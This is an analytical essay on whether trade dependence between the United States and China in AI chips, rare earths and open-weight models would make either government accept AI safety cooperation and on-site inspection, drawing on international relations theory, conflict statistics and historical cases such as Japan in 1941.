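# Whether economic interdependence helps or hinders cooperation on AI governance between rival states

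## Who depends on whom in AI, and what governments are asked to agree to

Two economies are interdependent when both would suffer economically if trade, investment or supply between them stopped. The United States and China are interdependent in artificial intelligence (AI). Chinese companies want chips that American companies design, and American factories use metals that Chinese companies refine. The two states are also the leading rivals in AI, and each has reasons to want the other to accept limits on the technology, or at least to disclose what its companies are building. Whether their trade makes either government more willing to do so is disputed.

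Buying more American chips could make China either more or less willing to accept outside checks on its AI laboratories. If those laboratories ran on American chips, China would have a supply to lose, and Washington could make further sales depend on the checks. But China's leaders might also conclude that they should never have given a rival that leverage, and put their effort into Chinese chips instead of an agreement. If China bought few American chips, it would lose little by refusing the checks, unless it wanted the chips badly enough to allow access to its laboratories in exchange. The size of the trade therefore doesn't settle whether China would accept the checks, which depends on what each side could do without, for how long, and what the checks would expose.

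### Interdependence, vulnerability and leverage

The standard terms come from the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who distinguished two kinds of exposure in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). Sensitivity is how much and how quickly a change abroad harms a state before it has adjusted its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the state has had time to find substitutes for what it lost.

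An order issued in June 2026 shows the difference between sensitivity and vulnerability. The US Commerce Department required the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* All of those users were sensitive to the order, but their vulnerability depended on what they could switch to. An office that had a comparable model running within a week was hardly vulnerable, while one that had built its network defences around the withdrawn model might have been.

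Two states seldom depend on each other equally. Keohane and Nye argued that this asymmetry is a source of power, because the state that would suffer less from a break can threaten one or demand concessions for avoiding it. Leverage is the ability to influence another government by offering or withholding something its economy needs. American chips give Washington leverage over Beijing only as long as Chinese companies want them and cannot make equally good ones at home, regardless of how many they bought in the past.

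A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that the state controlling them can cut others off. The clearest example in AI is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns on silicon using machines sold by a single Dutch company, ASML. Governments usually use chokepoints through export controls, which ban foreign sales of listed goods or technology or require a government licence for them.

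### What China needs

American companies design most of the advanced chips that data centres use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, fabricates the majority of the chips in AI data centres, and it relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. The stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each processor come mainly from South Korea. Washington has blocked sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022, but the United States firmly controls only the design stage. To restrict the other stages, it needs the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments to cooperate, or it has to claim legal authority over the American technology inside their companies' products.

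Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power, estimated the resulting gap in chip production for 2026. It expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make about 1.5 million chips, with the combined processing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured by processing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the error range.

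Accumulated chip stocks look much the same. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, but their shares are clearly far from equal. The 5 per cent figure excludes smuggled chips and, because it measures ownership, chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to require licences for large rentals of that kind, as Ganglani (2026) reported in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*.

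China's vulnerability depends on what it could make if foreign supply ended altogether, and memory would be the tightest constraint at first. A teardown of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026, and calculates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The gap in usable memory narrows from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. By then weak processors become the limit, because Chinese foundries cannot buy the best lithography machines and probably won't have Chinese-made ones until after 2030.

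If that is right, China stays vulnerable for the rest of the decade. But these are forecasts about an industry with the full backing of the Chinese state, and the H100-equivalent measures only a chip's rated performance. It omits software, where Huawei is well behind, and the linking of many chips into one system, where Huawei is arguably at its most competitive.

American sales could fill much of the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so such a shipment would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's entire 2026 output. Yet Chinese buyers have shown little interest in the H200s that Washington will license. In November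 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A buyer that holds back like this gives up computing power now to be less vulnerable later. In the meantime, offering more H200s gives Washington less bargaining power than the compute figures suggest.

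### What the United States needs

China's strongest chokepoint is rare earths, a group of metals needed for magnets and electronics. China mines most of them and refines an even larger share. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths, and the resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe, according to Ganglani. Those shortages showed sensitivity, but American vulnerability is harder to measure because it depends on how soon mines and refineries elsewhere can replace the Chinese ones, and such projects take years.

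Sources differ on whether China agreed to end its controls or only pause them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" them. Ganglani describes a pause, under a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The expiry date fits a pause better, and in that case Beijing can still use the controls but has agreed not to for now.

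China also produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium and most of its germanium, two minor metals used in specialised chips, lasers and optical fibre. It began requiring export licences for both in 2023. The metals are useful for coercion partly because the quantities are small, so a ban costs Chinese exporters little revenue but can hold up a much larger production line abroad.

Dependence on the Chinese market is of a different kind, because losing it costs American chip companies revenue but does not stop any American factory for lack of a part. The companies feel the loss before the government does, which gives them a reason to press Washington for looser controls.

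A newer dependence involves software. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, adapt and run on their own machines. The Republican chairs of two US House committees spent seven months examining how American companies use these models. In their report, published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), they say that companies ranging from start-ups to Fortune 500 firms have adopted the models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and perform almost as well as the best American systems.

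The news agency IANS reported in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) that Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them summarizes roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months. This estimate is a small but direct measure of vulnerability, since it covers the time the company would need to switch to a substitute.

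The chairs compare the models to Huawei's network equipment, which spread through rural America because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly right about leverage, because Beijing cannot recall a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has a contract with a Chinese developer. China could still withhold future models. The chairs cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and note that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026 were far more exposed, because they had no copies of the models they were using.

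### Forms of cooperation, from talks to inspection

Safety cooperation is joint work to reduce AI risks, ranging from conversation to agreed limits. Much of it involves transparency demands, which are requests that a state or its companies reveal information, records, sites or equipment to outsiders. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain why a government might hold back. Joint safety research can advance dangerous capabilities as a side effect, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner an opening to do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in software the two sides build together. As a first guess, then, the more a form of cooperation reveals, the harder it will be to get governments to agree to it.

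| Form | What a government reveals | Between Washington and Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Its views and worries | Yes |
| Incident warnings | That a system has failed, and something of how | Yes, on paper |
| Shared tests | Test methods and some of a model's abilities | No |
| Disclosure of training runs | The size and timing of its largest projects | No |
| Chip counts | How many advanced AI chips it has, and where | No |
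| On-site inspection | Buildings, equipment, records and staff | No |

The two governments have announced nothing beyond the second row of the table. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for AI incidents, in nearly identical statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They have also made promises about conduct. In November 2024 they agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, and in November 2026, by Bessent's account, they agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved. The table omits such promises because a government can make them without revealing anything, which also leaves the other side with little means of knowing whether it keeps them.

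Scientists have cooperated more than their governments have. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do, and that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017.

The lower rows are forms of verification, or checking that a party keeps its commitments, through inspection, records, sensors or intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes what each would involve. In a shared test, the visiting side has to know that it is testing the real model, and the host has to know that the model's weights won't leak. A sealed-off area of the chip that runs only code both sides have approved could help with both, though existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined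 state.

To let outsiders check its training runs, a data centre would keep a register of what its chips did. The outsiders would re-run a sample of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The data centre would then have to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain to hide a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted facility "a tall order".

Inspectors can visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. In a more sophisticated method, each chip can report its rough location, which servers around the world confirm by timing its replies. This method requires no visits, but it fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and fakes the signal.

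A rival can also estimate how many chips a country has without its permission, but only roughly. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the power capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the cooling units visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales record to work out which chips it probably held. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American site, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. That fourfold range is narrow enough to show that China is behind but would be of little use for policing a limit on chips, so rivals still have a reason to ask for inspectors.

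The rows are only roughly in order. For instance, inspectors could check, without seeing any code, that a group of chips has too narrow a data connection to the outside to join a large training run spread over many sites. That might expose less than a full register of training runs would.

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that physical inspection could begin at once, while most of the less intrusive technical methods needed years of development. Governments that want verification soon would therefore have to ask for the kind of access that rivals most dislike giving. Tracking chips is feasible largely because so few companies make them, but foreign suppliers' records don't cover the chips that China produces for itself.

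### Questions for each case

Rival governments were bargaining over trade and inspection long before AI. Five questions make those older episodes comparable with the dispute over chips.

- What did one government ask of the other? A promise to talk and a promise to admit inspectors both count as agreements, and they sit at opposite ends of the table.
- What trade was at stake? Stopping a sale that already takes place is a different threat from refusing to begin one.
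- Who could hurt whom, and for how long? The volume of trade is a poor guide to this. The test is what each side would still have lacked after a year or two of looking for substitutes.
- What did the two sides agree, and did the trade have anything to do with it? Governments also sign agreements for military or domestic reasons, and a treaty that coincides with a trade deal may owe nothing to it.
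- Did they keep the agreement, and could anyone outside tell?

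## Does trade make rival states less hostile?

Most research on trade between rivals is about war, and very little is about agreements. Political scientists and economists have compared thousands of pairs of countries to see whether those that trade more fight less. Most studies find that they do, although the result depends a good deal on how researchers measure trade. Researchers agree less about why. For AI, the reason matters more than the average effect, because it determines whether chip sales would make Beijing more careful or speed up its search for substitutes.

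### Two ways trade might prevent war

The older liberal argument is that trade raises the opportunity cost of war. War disrupts trade, so the more two countries earn from trading with each other, the more they would give up by fighting.

Countries at war seldom lose all their trade with each other. Grinberg (2026) points out in *The paradox of wartime commerce* that the belligerents in most great-power wars since 1854 went on trading. Britain allowed exports of machine guns to its enemies at the start of the First World War, and Russian gas flowed through Ukrainian pipelines for nearly three years after the invasion of February 2022. Using data from 1950 to 2000, Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) estimated in *Make Trade Not War?* that trade between two countries in armed conflict fell on average more than 35 per cent below its expected level and took about 17 years to recover. Grinberg adds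 that governments at war keep the trade that helps their own economies without doing much for the enemy's army. Advanced AI chips would probably be among the first goods they stopped trading.

In *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) raised the more basic objection that a government can demand more if it knows its opponent is afraid of losing trade. In their example, states A and B quarrel over $100, and each has an even chance of winning it in a war. War would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, but only B knows its own exact cost. A offers B $30. B would gain $50 on average from fighting, minus its war costs, so it accepts the offer if those costs are at least $20 and fights if they are lower.

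Now suppose that peace also brings each state $10 from trade. A can cut its offer to $20 and keep the difference, because B's gains from trade make up for the smaller offer. The same opponents accept as before, so war is just as likely.

The example leaves out part of A's calculation. A would also lose $10 of trade in a war, which gives it a reason to avoid bargaining too hard. If all of B's possible war costs are equally likely, A does best by offering $40, with or without trade. There is a one-in-four chance that B refuses this offer without trade, but with trade the offer is worth $50 to B, which always accepts. If only B earned the $10, A's best offer would fall by $5, and the risk of war would be half what it is without trade. Opportunity cost can therefore prevent war, and it does so best when both sides would lose trade.

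Gartzke and colleagues prefer another explanation, known as costly signalling. Wars often start because each government exaggerates its willingness to fight and neither can tell whether the other is bluffing. Trade and finance give governments valuable economic ties that they can damage without going to war. A bluffing government would rather keep the income from those ties, so one that sacrifices it shows that it is serious, and its opponent has reason to improve the offer.

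Their first example is the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France sent troops into Morocco and Germany demanded compensation. After talks broke down, France and Britain began withdrawing funds from German banks. By September the withdrawals were threatening the German currency, and in November Germany accepted a French protectorate over Morocco. The second is the Suez crisis of 1956. Five days after British and French forces attacked Egypt, the US government began selling pounds and threatened to block Britain's access to the International Monetary Fund's reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

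Both episodes look at least as much like coercion as signalling. Britain gave way when its currency was in danger, and it may not have needed to learn anything about American resolve. Still, if economic pressure does replace force, then sanctions and export controls can help rivals avoid fighting. A chip embargo would then be compatible with peace, but it would not help inspectors gain access to data centres.

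### Why governments distrust dependence

Realists expect governments to put security first, because no higher authority will protect them. They see interdependence as "just another word for vulnerability", as the review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* puts it. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In the 1930s Nazi Germany bought a large share of the exports of Bulgaria, Hungary and other small countries in south-eastern Europe. This trade mattered little to the German economy but a great deal to theirs, so Germany could gain influence from the mere possibility of stopping it. Kenneth Waltz argued more generally in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states try to control what they depend on or to depend on it less.

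A government may also turn down a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. Joseph Grieco put this into a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains from a deal, W is what its partner gains, and k is how much the state minds the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Say a deal is worth 10 to the United States and 16 to China. If Washington cares only about its own gain, k is 0 and the deal is worth 10. If k is 1, the value drops to 4, and if k is 2, it drops to −2, so Washington refuses a deal that would have made it better off. Grieco expected k to be higher between enemies than between allies.

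Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal, in separate 1991 papers, replied that relative gains matter only under certain conditions. Powell argued that they matter when a state's partner can turn its extra gains into a military advantage worth using. When war would be ruinous for everyone, a state has less reason to refuse a deal that benefits its partner more. Snidal argued that relative gains matter most when there are only two major states. When there are many, a government that turns down a deal with one rival falls behind all the others that accept such deals, so focusing on a single rival's gains puts it at a disadvantage.

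AI is close to Snidal's two-state case, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Powell's reply is somewhat more reassuring, because both countries have nuclear weapons and neither could expect to gain from a major war. But either could use a lead in AI for cyberattacks or espionage without going to war, so the destructiveness of war does not remove the problem.

Relative gains also matter more in some parts of a bargain than in others. Sharing a warning about a failed AI system gives neither side much of a lead. Trading chips for inspections, however, would give China more computing power, so Washington might refuse even if it wanted the inspections.

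### Trade expectations and Japan in 1941

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) is the best-known attempt to explain why liberals and realists can each point to supporting cases. Copeland argues that present trade matters less than leaders' expectations of future trade. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) debated the book with Copeland in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*.

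Copeland's example is a country whose economy would be worth 100 without trade and 110 with it. Because the country specialises and stops making some of what it buys, its economy would fall to 85 if its partner later cut off trade. Liberals focus on the gain of 10, and realists focus on the loss of 15 compared with never having traded. Copeland adds the two to get a dependence of 25.

Those 25 points can encourage peace or war, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue. If they do, they have good reason to keep the peace, because a war would put all 25 at risk. If they expect to lose the trade whatever they do, staying peaceful no longer protects it, and they may decide to fight before decline sets in, especially if force could secure the missing supplies.

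Leaders' expectations depend partly on their partner's situation. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six developments that, in Copeland's account, can make a partner less reliable. For instance, the partner may come to fear the dependent country's growth, or the partner's legislature may reject its executive's economic policy. Both possibilities are familiar to people in Beijing who follow American chip policy.

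Copeland's main example is Japan, which depended on American oil. When the United States cut off the supply in 1941, Japanese leaders thought their economy might eventually recover, but that the United States and the Soviet Union, which had plenty of oil, would grow stronger in the meantime. They tried three rounds of diplomacy to get the sanctions relaxed and moved decisively towards war only in late November, once it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way.

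In Copeland's reading, Roosevelt refused because Japan would have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union, which was already struggling to hold off Germany, and Tokyo was unwilling to promise otherwise. The case shows that a rival's trade expectations can be hard to restore, because the government applying the pressure may not want to restore them if it fears what the rival would do with the supplies.

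Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, finds the timing odd because Japan should have attacked before the embargo if fear of losing future trade drove it to war. Copeland replies that governments usually try to repair trade through diplomacy first. Shea also objects that a country can adjust after a cut-off and return to its earlier level, say 100. Copeland answers that this recovery helps little if the country's rivals have reached 120 or 130 by then.

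Copeland plays down domestic politics because Japanese leaders rarely mentioned it in their deliberations. Benjamin Fordham objects that assassinations and other pressures had already helped to select an uncompromising leadership, and that different leaders might have responded differently to the same embargo. Gartzke (2017), in *Theoretical and Methodological Reflections on Economic Interdependence and War*, also argues that if everything depends on what leaders believe about future trade, Copeland needs to explain where those beliefs come from, and he says little about it. Relative gains still matter when governments look ahead, because a government that can see trade will strengthen its rival more has a reason to dislike that trade.

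Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis or war among great powers between 1790 and 1991, judged that economic interdependence mattered in 30, and found that his theory of trade expectations fitted almost all of those. Morelli and Sonno point out that this sample leaves out countries that traded heavily and never reached a crisis, which would be the best evidence for the liberal argument. The cases are good evidence that fear of losing trade can contribute to war, but they cannot show how often trade prevents it.

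### A China that expects fewer chips

Chinese planners have good reason to doubt that they can rely on American chips, because Washington keeps changing its export policy. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, note that Washington lifted limits on exports of chip-design software in July 2025, moved to case-by-case licences for Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, and put surcharges on some sales instead of blocking them. Each step loosened the controls, but Washington can tighten them again.

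Copeland's theory implies that selling China more H200s this year would do little to reassure Beijing unless it also expected sales to continue. Weak Chinese demand for H200s fits the theory but is only modest support for it, because demand could also be weak if Beijing had simply decided to protect Huawei from competition.

The darker prediction is that a country expecting to be cut off may use force. Japan could hope to capture oilfields in South-East Asia, but Pham and Scholten argue that China could not capture advanced chipmaking by invading Taiwan, because TSMC's best production lines rely on suppliers in several other countries. ASML's machines use German light sources and optics, most of the design software is American, and speciality chemicals come from Japan. ASML and TSMC can also reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely, so an invader might be unable to run the factories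 even if it captured them intact.

Pham and Scholten argue that chokepoints deter war better than a high volume of trade does. Russia sold Europe enormous quantities of energy, yet it invaded Ukraine and redirected its exports with manageable disruption. China would find it much harder to replace ASML. But export controls give China a strong reason to try, and the closer it gets to making everything itself, the less it would lose in a war.

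Pham and Scholten's conclusion depends on their acknowledged assumption that the risk of war over Taiwan is spread fairly evenly over the short and long term. Someone who thought the next few years were by far the most dangerous might accept a faster Chinese push for self-sufficiency in exchange for keeping China behind now.

Relative gains in AI may also make the deterrent to war weaker than the chokepoints suggest. American AI companies rely on TSMC's most advanced factories, and Washington bars China from buying most of the AI chips made there. A war that stopped those factories could therefore damage American AI more than Chinese AI, though China would still suffer badly in other ways.

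Under a safety agreement, Beijing has reason to admit inspectors in exchange for chips only if it expects to get more chips with the inspectors than without them. If it thinks Washington will tighten export controls regardless, it gains nothing by exposing its laboratories to inspection. If it thinks Nvidia's lobbying will keep the chips coming anyway, it has no need to admit inspectors. Issue linkage, in which a concession on one subject depends on a concession on another, therefore requires Beijing to believe both the threat to withhold chips and the promise to supply them. Copeland's theory explains why the promise matters, but he developed it to explain war, and it offers little guidance on how a government could make such a promise believable.

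### What the statistics show

The statistical studies are only indirect evidence about AI agreements because they count armed disputes, usually defined as cases in which one government threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The data would not include an AI safety agreement, a refused inspection or a chip embargo, so two governments could have no recorded disputes and still never reach an agreement.

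John Oneal and Bruce Russett produced much of the evidence for the liberal side. They measure how much trade with a partner matters to a country's economy by dividing that trade by the country's gross domestic product (GDP). In *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), they first tested all pairs of countries from 1950 to 1992 and found no link between trade and peace. Trade did reduce disputes among neighbours and among pairs that included a major power. This group, which includes the United States and China, accounts for most disputes.

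Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, studied a sample from 1870 to 1938 that included 270 disputes and 14 wars, and found instead that closer trade ties went with more conflict. To measure how close the ties were, Barbieri took the share of each country's total trade that was with the other, multiplied the two shares, and took the square root. This gives the importance of the relationship, which Barbieri then multiplied by a score for how equal the shares were (1 minus the difference between them).

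The two measures can give very different results for the same pair of states. Suppose two nearly closed economies each have foreign trade equal to only 2 per cent of GDP, half of it with each other. Their interdependence is a very high 0.5 on Barbieri's measure but only 0.01 on Oneal and Russett's, because losing the trade would hardly hurt either economy.

The choice of measure is probably only part of the explanation. Martin and colleagues note that Barbieri did not control for distance. Neighbours trade more than distant countries and have more to fight about, so leaving distance out can make trade seem to cause conflict. Morelli and Sonno used a measure closer to Barbieri's, the share of two countries' imports that come from each other, but with data from after 1950 and controls for distance. They found that higher dependence was associated with fewer conflicts.

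Gartzke and colleagues studied capital as well as trade between 1951 and 1985. They measured how few restrictions each government placed on foreign payments and how large foreign direct investment was relative to the country's economy. For a typical pair of neighbours without an alliance, the chance of a new dispute in a given year was about 1 per cent. Raising both capital measures by one standard deviation cut that chance by 73 per cent.

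That is a large effect, but the investment figures were available for only about a tenth of the sample. The measures also capture a country's overall openness to foreign capital, not whether the two countries invest in each other. Opportunity cost could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't establish that signalling was the cause.

Martin and colleagues separated trade between two countries from the trade each does with everyone else. They expected trade between the two to discourage conflict and trade with others to encourage it, since a country with many partners can more easily do without one. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the growth in both kinds of trade between 1970 and 2000 raised the yearly risk of armed conflict from 3.67 to 4.46 per cent. If their trade with each other had fallen back to its 1970 level while their other trade stayed at its 2000 level,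 the risk in 2000 would have been 4.81 per cent.

The evidence that two-way trade reduces conflict is weaker than the evidence that wider openness to trade increases it. The peaceful effect of two-way trade disappeared when Martin and colleagues followed the same pairs of countries over time, which they attributed to poor trade data for countries in conflict. The harmful effect of openness held up in their tests, though other studies have found that openness reduces conflict, according to a Cato Institute research brief. The combined effect of two-way trade and openness was extremely small for countries more than 2,000 kilometres apart. Washington and Beijing are about 11,000 kilometres apart, so these estimates give little reason to expect trade to change the risk of war between them much in either direction.

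All such studies must account for the possibility that peace causes trade, since companies avoid markets where they expect a war. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using improvements in air transport relative to shipping. Cheaper air freight increased trade more for some pairs of countries than for others, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. Between 1962 and 2014, the additional trade made conflicts less likely and less intense. This is good evidence that trade can reduce fighting on average, and it makes reverse causation a less convincing explanation for the older results.

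There is much less evidence about disputes that stop short of force. Gartzke and colleagues cite work by Erik Gartzke and Dong-Joon Jo, who found that pairs of liberal states had fewer military conflicts with each other than other pairs did, but more non-military ones. The United States and China are not such a pair, so the finding may not apply to them. If it does, closer trade could make war less likely while leading to more disputes like the one over rare earths in 2025.

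## How economic pressure can win or block an inspection agreement

A government that admits a rival's inspectors to its data centres may gain security from the agreement, but it also gives away secrets. Trade can tip the balance if the rival makes it depend on the answer. A simple rule shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real government. A state accepts inspection if

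s + (p − q)t > c

Here s is the state's security gain from the agreement, t is the value of the trade at stake, and c is the harm to the state from what the inspectors learn. The state expects to keep the trade with probability p if it accepts inspection and with probability q if it refuses. Accepting is therefore worth s + pt − c, refusing is worth qt, and the state accepts when accepting is worth more.

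Suppose an inspection agreement would bring a state a security gain worth 10 but require it to give up something worth 40, and the trade at stake is worth 100. On security grounds alone, the state would refuse. But if it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping the trade by accepting and only a 30 per cent chance by refusing, accepting also adds 60 to the expected value of its trade. The total gain is then 70, which exceeds the 40 it gives up, so it accepts.

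| What the state expects | p | q | t | s + (p − q)t | With c = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the trade only if it accepts | 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 70 | Accepts |
| To lose the trade anyway | 0.5 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Refuses |
| To keep the trade anyway | 0.9 | 0.8 | 100 | 20 | Refuses |
| To need the trade less, having found substitutes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 40 | 34 | Refuses |

In the second and third rows, the trade is as valuable as before, but the state's answer has too little effect on whether it keeps that trade. The state has to believe both the threat that trade will be cut off if it refuses and the promise that trade will continue if it complies. Making both credible is hard, because a government that proves it is willing to cut off trade also gives its partner reason to doubt its promises.

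The last row concerns vulnerability, which t measures. With p and q as in the first row, the state accepts only if t is above 50. If substitutes reduce t by a fifth each year, the state would still accept by a narrow margin after three years and would refuse after four.

Being inspected can also make a state safer. In 1967, West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on West Germany's nuclear industry, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). But West German officials also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that they were not secretly building a bomb, which gave it less reason to attack. A 2026 book by Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can also make agreements more likely, because governments that had expected their rival to cheat may then take a chance on intensive verification.

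### Linking trade to inspection

The economists Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett gave an early account of issue linkage in 1979. Two governments that can't find an acceptable deal on either of two subjects separately may still find one that combines them. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) notes that scholars expect this to work when the two sides differ over which subject matters most.

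Suppose Washington would gain 50 from inspecting Chinese data centres and Beijing would lose 30, the difference between c and s above. Beijing would gain 60 from a sale of US chips to China, and Washington would lose 20 because the sale would strengthen a rival. Beijing would refuse the inspections alone and Washington would refuse the sale alone, but a deal combining them would leave each 30 better off. The deal works only if Washington is only moderately concerned about relative gains. If it counted the sale as a loss of 60, it would refuse the combined deal too.

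The best evidence that linkage works comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) compared similar European alliance negotiations from 1860 to 1945, including those that failed, and found that offers of trade substantially increased the chance of agreement. This is encouraging, but alliances are easier to agree on than inspections between rivals, because would-be allies usually fear a common enemy and so have less reason to mind each other's gains, and most alliance treaties don't require anyone to open secret sites.

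Linking issues can also change a country's domestic politics. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, where domestic opposition to opening markets is strong. Linking farm trade to other issues helped overcome that opposition by raising the stakes, and international institutions made the link more credible. Chinese AI companies that are short of chips might similarly press Beijing to accept inspections. However, no institution ties chip sales to AI safety commitments the way trade bodies can tie together the parts of a trade deal.

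### Why governments seldom offer rivals trade

In *The trouble with carrots* (1999), the American political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments rarely use linkage, even though it could benefit both sides, because such bargains are hard to observe and enforce. His example is a suspected Russian nuclear test in 1997. The United States accused Russia of breaking the test ban after instruments detected seismic activity in the Kara Sea. Russia denied it, and the dispute lasted months, until outside experts examined the American data and concluded that a nuclear explosion could not have produced the readings.

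Even when each side can see what the other is doing, one side can get what it wants first and then walk away unless both deliver at the same time. Under its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea received fuel oil and investment in two civilian reactors, while the inspections that would have revealed its past weapons work were not due until about 2000. By late 1998 there were signs that North Korea would back out.

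If the United States supplied chips to China in exchange for AI inspections, China might take the greater risk. Inspectors could learn a great deal in their first few visits, and China could not take that information back. The chips would arrive over several years, and Washington could revoke the export licences at any point. China would therefore bear much of the harm from inspection at the start and get the benefit of the chips later. Tying each batch of chips to a stage of inspection would reduce what each side could lose if the other stopped cooperating.

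Drezner expects democracies to make such promises to each other more easily, because voters and legislatures can punish leaders who break their word. That helps little between the United States and China, which is not a democracy. It may not even make American promises much more credible, because a president can promise export licences that Congress or the next president later withdraws.

### Why rivals concede less than allies

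Severe economic pressure can fail while milder pressure succeeds. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner, 1999) contrasts two cases from the early 1990s. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, yet it refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. The United States put far milder pressure on Israel, withholding $10 billion in loan guarantees to make it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. The Israeli prime minister refused and lost the 1992 election, and the next government agreed to stop.

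Drezner argues that governments look ahead to their next dispute. A state that gives in to a rival makes the rival stronger and gains a reputation for yielding. It worries much less about giving in to an ally, because it expects few serious conflicts with one. Rivals are therefore quicker than allies to threaten each other with sanctions, but they win smaller concessions. When sanctions would hurt the target far more than the sender, Drezner predicts significant concessions between allies and moderate ones between rivals. When the gap is smaller, he predicts that rivals will extract only minor concessions and allies won't threaten sanctions at all.

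This expectation of future conflict raises c in the acceptance rule. If Beijing thought that yielding on inspections would invite further demands, and put its loss from them at 35, c would rise from 40 to 75. It would then refuse inspections even with the best combination of threat and promise in the table, which is worth 70.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because Iraq and Israel differed in more than their relations with Washington. Iraq had to surrender a country it had conquered, while Israel only had to stop building. Washington also wanted Saddam Hussein removed from power, so the Iraqi government had reason to think sanctions would continue whatever it conceded. This low p could explain much of Iraq's stubbornness, even if Iraq had no concern for its reputation.

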